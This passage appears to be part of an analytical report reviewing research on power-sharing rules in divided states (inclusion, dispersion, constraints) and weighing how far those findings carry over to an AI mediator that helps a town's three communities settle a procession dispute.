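The scores come from a dataset that Strøm, Gates and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Inclusion, Dispersion, and Constraint*. It records 19 rules in 180 countries from 1975 to 2010. The paper's factor analysis, a method for finding which items tend to occur together, grouped the rules into these three families.

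Lijphart's joint government and minority veto are forms of inclusive power-sharing, and his group autonomy is close to dispersive power-sharing. His four elements don't include constraining rules, which protect a resident of C as a person rather than as a member of C and so also cover people who belong to no community.

The scores mostly describe rules on paper. Sambanis (2020), in *Power-Sharing and Peace-Building*, points out that Cyprus scores among the most inclusive countries from 1975 to 2010. Its 1960 constitution is technically still in force, but the island has been divided since 1974, and the internationally recognised government doesn't represent the Turkish Cypriots in the north.

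### Civil war and the survival of democracy

*Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace* (Gates, Graham and colleagues, 2016) used global data on the three families to study where civil wars began and recurred. It found that only constraining institutions made war less likely. The paper argues that this is because the other two families mostly serve political leaders. A reserved ministry gives a minority politician a job, but it doesn't stop the police from beating that politician's voters. Independent courts and civil liberties can protect the voters too, and people who feel safe have less reason to join a rebellion.

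In a later paper, several of the same researchers described the result a little less starkly, saying that inclusive rules also helped in societies that had recently had a civil war. Graham, Miller and Strøm found a similar pattern when they asked whether countries that were democracies in one year were still democracies five years later. They allowed for income, economic growth, oil, ethnic diversity and past breakdowns, among other things. The five-year gap reduces the risk of mistaking a failing government's last-minute reforms for the cause of its collapse.

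In the final results, published in 2017, the average democracy had a 95.1% chance of surviving five years. A country one standard deviation higher on the constraining score had a 97.5% chance, or about half the risk of failure. Inclusive and dispersive rules made no clear difference overall.

The results differed for democracies that were at peace but had been through a civil war in the previous ten years. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles of each scale, constraining rules raised the likelihood that democracy would survive by 20.9% and inclusive rules raised it by 8.3%, while dispersive rules lowered it by 19.7%. After a war, leaders may fear for their lives if they lose an election, and a guaranteed place in government makes losing less dangerous. Regional governments with their own taxes and police have more means to start fighting again, and dispersive rules were associated with democracies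 breaking down through renewed civil war. In one of the checks, inclusive rules made democracy less likely to survive in countries with no current or recent civil war.

These post-war figures rest on only 31 periods of democracy. The 2016 version of the study had 22, calculated the effects somewhat differently, and ranked inclusive rules slightly ahead of constraining ones. Sambanis then used a different list of conflicts, which changed the countries and years that counted as post-war. The estimated effects changed massively, and he found substantial support for the claim that regional autonomy makes renewed war less likely. The original finding about federalism is therefore not a sound reason for the council to choose or reject separate models for each community. The result for constraining rules is more robust, since Graham and his co-authors also found it in ten groups of difficult cases,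 including poor countries and countries with a history of ethnic war.

### Rules on paper and power in practice

A constitution can promise a group a share of power that the group never gets. One study found that parties to peace agreements carried out about 75% of the political pacts, but only 55% of the territorial pacts and 34.5% of the military ones. Bormann, Cederman and colleagues (2019), in *Power-sharing*, therefore asked whether formal rules work by changing who actually governs.

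They combined the scores for inclusive and dispersive rules with yearly records of which ethnic groups actually held executive power or regional autonomy. They then estimated how much the rules changed the sharing of power, and how much that sharing changed the risk of an ethnic civil war, defined as a conflict with at least 25 battle deaths in a year. In the simplest version of this method, multiplying the two results gives the effect the rules have through power-sharing in practice. Any remaining effect is a direct effect of the rules, perhaps because people expect to benefit from them later.

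Inclusive rules brought more ethnic groups into government but had no clear effect on the total risk of ethnic war. Bormann and colleagues explained this by separating 35 conflicts between governments and excluded groups from 15 among groups that were governing together. Wider inclusion made rebellion by excluded groups less likely but fighting between governing partners more likely. Going from no inclusive rules to all of them lowered the average yearly chance of rebellion by 0.017 percentage points and raised that of fighting between partners by 0.023 points. Both changes are small, even for events as rare as civil wars.

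Dispersive rules had a weak effect in the expected direction by giving more people regional autonomy, which slightly reduced the risk of ethnic conflict. Neither family of rules had a clear effect except through what governments did. The researchers also reversed the order of their model to test whether power-sharing worked only because formal rules supported it. They found that it did not, so an unwritten habit of governing together may do as much as a written guarantee. Switzerland's constitution, for example, doesn't require the broad coalitions that govern the country.

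Guarantees can also leave out people who never joined the deal. *Peace for our time* examines African and Asian peace agreements from 1989 to 2006. Agreements that shared power through particular people were associated with fewer battle deaths in conflicts outside the agreement, while agreements that changed the structure of government made later rebellions easier. A council that satisfies the leaders of A, B and C may not satisfy the town's smaller groups.

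### Power is shared where war already threatens

Governments don't share power at random, which weakens all these comparisons. Wucherpfennig's *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* uses a simple model to show when governments share power. In the model, a government either excludes an ethnic group or offers it a fixed share of power. The group then either stays peaceful or fights for full power. Both sides know the odds, and the group discounts the offer if it thinks the government might break its promise.

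Suppose control of the state is worth 100 points and each side would lose 20 by fighting. The government can offer a share worth 40 points, but the country's courts and parliament are weak, so the group values the promise at only 30.

| Group's chance of winning | Its expected gain from fighting | If excluded | If offered a share | Government's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −10 | Stays peaceful | Stays peaceful | Exclude |
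| 40% | 20 | Fights | Stays peaceful | Share |
| 55% | 35 | Fights | Fights | Exclude |

The government has no reason to give anything to the weakest group, which wouldn't fight. It shares power with the middle group because it then keeps 70 points, compared with an expected 40 from a fight. The strongest group would fight with or without an offer, so making one gains the government nothing. The full model also allows for governments that fight one group to look tough to others. Such a government may exclude a group it could have satisfied.

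A simple comparison of included and excluded groups can then be badly misleading. For example, weak groups might rebel in 1% of years, while stronger groups would rebel in 10% of years if excluded and 4% if included. If governments include only the stronger groups, an observer would see conflict in 4% of years with power-sharing and 1% without it, and might conclude that power-sharing causes war, although it has prevented more than half of the stronger groups' rebellions. If governments instead exclude the most dangerous groups for fear of a coup, the comparison will make power-sharing look more peaceful than it is.

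Wucherpfennig estimated the government's choice and the group's response together to account for the government's expectation of a fight. The data had 29,734 yearly observations of ethnic groups between 1946 and 2017. Groups shared power in 10,644 of these, and a conflict started in 221. Power-sharing reduced conflict on average. An ordinary statistical method understated this benefit by almost 20%, and by more for groups that had fought before.

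This answers part of the critics' case, but it depends on the model being roughly right. The model considers one challenger at a time, and Wucherpfennig had to use a group's share of the population to measure both its strength and the share of power it might receive. The result concerns actual inclusion in government, so it is compatible with the finding that formal inclusive rules do little by themselves.

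Selection probably affects constraining rules in the opposite way. In Strøm and colleagues' data, inclusive rules are common after civil conflict. Constraining rules are comparatively rare in states with a current or recent conflict, and are closely associated with electoral democracy. Inclusive rules therefore tend to be used in the hardest cases, while constraining rules may be credited with peace that existed before them. Graham and his co-authors tried to allow for this, partly by using countries' legal origins and colonial history to predict which rules they would have. But Sambanis concludes that comparisons across countries can't establish what power-sharing causes, because nobody has found a suitable source of variation in power-sharing that is unrelated to the risk of war.

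The model also suggests that the two families can support each other. If strong courts made the government's promise completely reliable, the share would be worth its full 40 points to the group with a 55% chance of winning, more than the 35 it could expect from fighting. The government could then make an offer the group would accept. In Wucherpfennig's estimates, governments with strong legal and political limits on their power almost always included very large groups, while governments with weak limits often left out the most powerful groups.

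### Whether power-sharing hardens identities

Critics argue that guaranteeing groups a permanent role in politics gives their leaders a reason to keep them separate, and rewards whichever party defends its group most aggressively. If so, power-sharing could reduce violence now but make the communities more hostile in twenty years, and a study of only the next five years could miss this.

Sambanis reviews several survey studies of this, and most found little. Elkins and Sides (2007) found no evidence that power-sharing institutions increased minorities' attachment to the state. Ray (2018) found that political inequality between ethnic groups weakened national pride, and that support for separatism grew when a group lost status. Ray's result suggests that inclusion could help, though Ray didn't test any particular rule.

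With Nils-Christian Bormann, Sambanis also examined African surveys on whether people felt more attached to their nation or their ethnic group. In the 2008 surveys, 88% of Tanzanians chose the nation, compared with 17% of Nigerians. Groups that faced active discrimination identified with the nation less than dominant groups did, but groups that shared power did not differ significantly from groups that merely lacked it. Few of the countries changed their institutions during the period, so the surveys reveal little about what happens after a country adopts power-sharing. Attachment to the nation is also an indirect measure, because a person can feel strongly Nigerian and still always vote for an ethnic party.

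Winner-takes-all voting, the alternative to power-sharing, may harden identities too. A study of more than 35,000 people in ten African countries found that they were more likely to describe themselves in ethnic terms when a competitive presidential election was close in time. A winner-takes-all vote on the procession could therefore make residents think of themselves as members of A or B, even if the council never wrote those names into a rule.

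Critics' strongest examples are federations with ethnic regions. Graham and colleagues cite a count of 11 such federations in modern history, of which only four were still unified countries in 2005. Defenders reply that many of the failed federations had forced groups together, and ask why they lasted as long as they did. The selection problem applies here too, since countries rarely adopt ethnic federalism unless their groups already want to govern themselves. The record justifies some concern about entrenchment, but it doesn't show that power-sharing causes it.

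A council could get better evidence about its own AI system than political scientists have about constitutions, because it can run randomized experiments. It could show half of the participants results broken down by community, and the other half only the total for the town. If the first group became less willing than the second to approve another community's proposals, the council would have evidence that showing the breakdown was deepening the division. It could repeat the test a year later to see whether the effect lasted.

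### From a constitution to an AI mediator

The argument for copying power-sharing into an AI system has three premises:

- Power-sharing has made violent conflict less likely in divided states.
- It did so through something that an AI mediator can also provide.
- Its costs would be no greater in an AI system.

The evidence moderately supports the first premise if power-sharing means that groups actually take part in government, but supports it less if power-sharing means only that they are promised a place in writing.

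The second premise has more serious problems. A constitution allocates offices, armies and money. A party with a ministry controls jobs and a budget, and it would lose them by going to war. An AI mediator mainly affects which options people consider and how those options are described. If it gives C a third of the weight when it drafts a statement, C gains no budget and no protection from the police. If a council then ignores the statement, C's share of the weight is equivalent to a guarantee that nobody carries out, and Bormann and colleagues' results give little reason to expect much from such guarantees.

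Influence over words and options can still matter, because residents can't approve a compromise that the system never shows them. If the council commits in advance to adopting whichever draft wins, a weight in the software also gives real power over the route. The comparison with power-sharing is therefore closest where the council has bound itself to the result, and weakest where the system only summarises what people think.

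A council can also stop using an AI system much more easily than a country can replace its constitution. This makes deadlock less harmful in one respect, because A, B and C can go back to an ordinary meeting if the system produces nothing they accept. But this helps only if the procession can go ahead without the system's approval.

Promises built into software are less reliable because software is easy to change. The strongest group in Wucherpfennig's model also had trouble making reliable promises. Amending a constitution may take years, but a developer could take just an afternoon to remove C's right to delay a draft, and C might not notice until it needed the delay. In the model, strong courts made a government's promise more valuable. For the town, a contract could require public notice and the agreement of all three communities before anyone changed the weights or vetoes, and an outside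 technician could check that the running system matched the contract.

Granting a protection casually and withdrawing it later would be a mistake. Sambanis reports that ethnic groups that have lost regional autonomy are more likely to come into conflict with the state, although many of those conflicts are non-violent. Losing a setting in an AI system is a much smaller matter, but a community might also take it as a sign that others no longer feel bound by the agreement. If the council isn't sure it can maintain a separate model for C, it should offer a trial with a stated end date.

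The third difference is scale. Power-sharing usually works through a small number of leaders who bargain with one another and can see what the others are getting. An AI system may have millions of separate conversations, and in most of them there is no representative of the other side and nothing to vote on. If each of the town's 10,000 residents asks it ten questions a year, and 1% of the answers leave out B's side of the story, it gives 1,000 bad answers a year. But the average resident would get one only every ten years and would have nothing to compare it with. B's veto over joint statements would not prevent these answers, so somebody would have to test samples of answers regularly instead of waiting for complaints.

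The incentive to call everything vital carries over more easily, because the veto rule creates it whatever institution applies the rule. An AI system could make the problem worse by helping B's leaders write a hundred plausible objections in a minute, so a limit of one veto per text would be even more useful here than in a parliament.

Quarrels between partners in government may carry over in a milder form. Including another group gives it less reason to attack the process from outside, but also adds a participant who can disagree with the others. If the reviewers argue more after a fourth group joins them, the town should compare those arguments with what the group was doing before it joined, rather than conclude that it has failed.

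None of the effect sizes carries over to AI. An 8.3% improvement in the survival of post-war democracies doesn't predict how many residents will accept a new route. The finding that inclusive rules helped only after civil war also doesn't mean that a peaceful town should avoid them in an AI system, since the explanation concerned leaders who feared they might be killed if they lost office.

### A floor of protections for every person

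Proportional vetoes already required the council to remove drafts that violate basic rights before a vote, and the findings about constraining rules give it another reason to do so. The council could extend this step into a floor, a short list of protections that every person has regardless of the vote. Weights and vetoes would then apply only to the remaining options.

A floor also leaves B more influence over everything else. Suppose eight of 20 drafts would close B's place of worship. B's proportional veto covers only five drafts, so B would have to use all of it against those eight. If the floor removes the eight first, B can rule out three of the remaining 12 for other reasons, such as the volume of the music.

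For the town, a floor might contain four rules:

- No draft may close a place of worship, drive anyone from their home or encourage violence against anyone.
- The system must answer residents' questions about their legal rights, even if a community's leaders would prefer it not to.
- It must not reveal a resident's community or votes to neighbours, employers or the council.
- Anyone whom an answer or decision harms can appeal to a person with the power to correct it.

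These rules don't depend on how large a group is or whether a person belongs to one. They would protect the hundred people with a small shrine, the child of parents from A and B, and a woman in C who disagrees with C's leaders. Weighting groups equally might give C's leaders more influence over the town without protecting her from them.

A list in the model's instructions isn't enough. The constraining family of power-sharing rules includes judicial review and secure terms for judges, because a right gives little protection if the government can dismiss whoever enforces it. In the town, someone outside the council should be able to stop the system from publishing a draft that falls below the floor. That person needs a fixed term that neither the council's majority nor the developer can end early because of an unpopular decision.

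The cross-national studies give this proposal only modest support. Constraining rules may be more common in countries that were already peaceful, and the studies measure them as a bundle, so nobody can tell from the overall score whether religious freedom or the ban on soldiers in parliament accounts for the result. The bundle even includes bans on ethnic parties, which would restrict B and C as well as A. Gates and colleagues also explain the result in terms of protection from a government that can repress people, and an AI mediator has no police. The better argument for a floor is that some losses are too serious to depend on whether a community has 10% or 30% of the population. It would hold even if the statistical results were wrong.

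### When communities disagree about the floor

A floor of protections can't be neutral between all the views in a divided society. A and B, for example, interpret freedom of religion differently. If the council lists A's interpretation as a protection, it settles the argument about the route in A's favor. C's leaders could also object that answering every resident's questions about legal rights encourages people to disobey religious teaching.

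This is a good reason to keep the floor short. "Everyone may practise their religion" is too broad, because both sides of the procession dispute can claim it. "No draft may close a place of worship" is narrow enough that people can usually tell whether a draft complies, and it leaves open the choice between the old route and the detour. A rule that would decide the current dispute in one side's favour should be negotiated rather than included in the floor.

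The communities could write the list together before the next dispute, but if each had a veto over every item, the list might end up empty. C's leaders could strike out the protection for dissenting members, and A's could strike out the appeal. The people who most need minimum protections often have leaders who would trade those protections away, so the list's authority can't rest only on agreement among leaders.

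A developer can start by building the protections in national law into the system. This imposes nothing new on any community, and people who think the law is wrong can try to change it through the courts or parliament. The council, for example, probably has no legal power to close B's place of worship by majority vote, and software that ranks drafts doesn't give it that power. This approach won't work where the law itself discriminates, as Bosnia's constitution does against people outside its three named groups. In such places a developer would have to go further than national law, probably by using international human rights standards, and some communities would see that as foreign interference.

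They would be partly right, because an outsider would be overriding a local decision. But leaving out the floor is also a decision about people's basic protections, since it lets the voting weights determine who has them. A developer should say openly which protections it has added to the law and why, then let the communities argue for changes. If C's leaders still reject the rule that protects dissenting members, the developer can offer to leave the town without the system, but it shouldn't offer to run the system without that rule.
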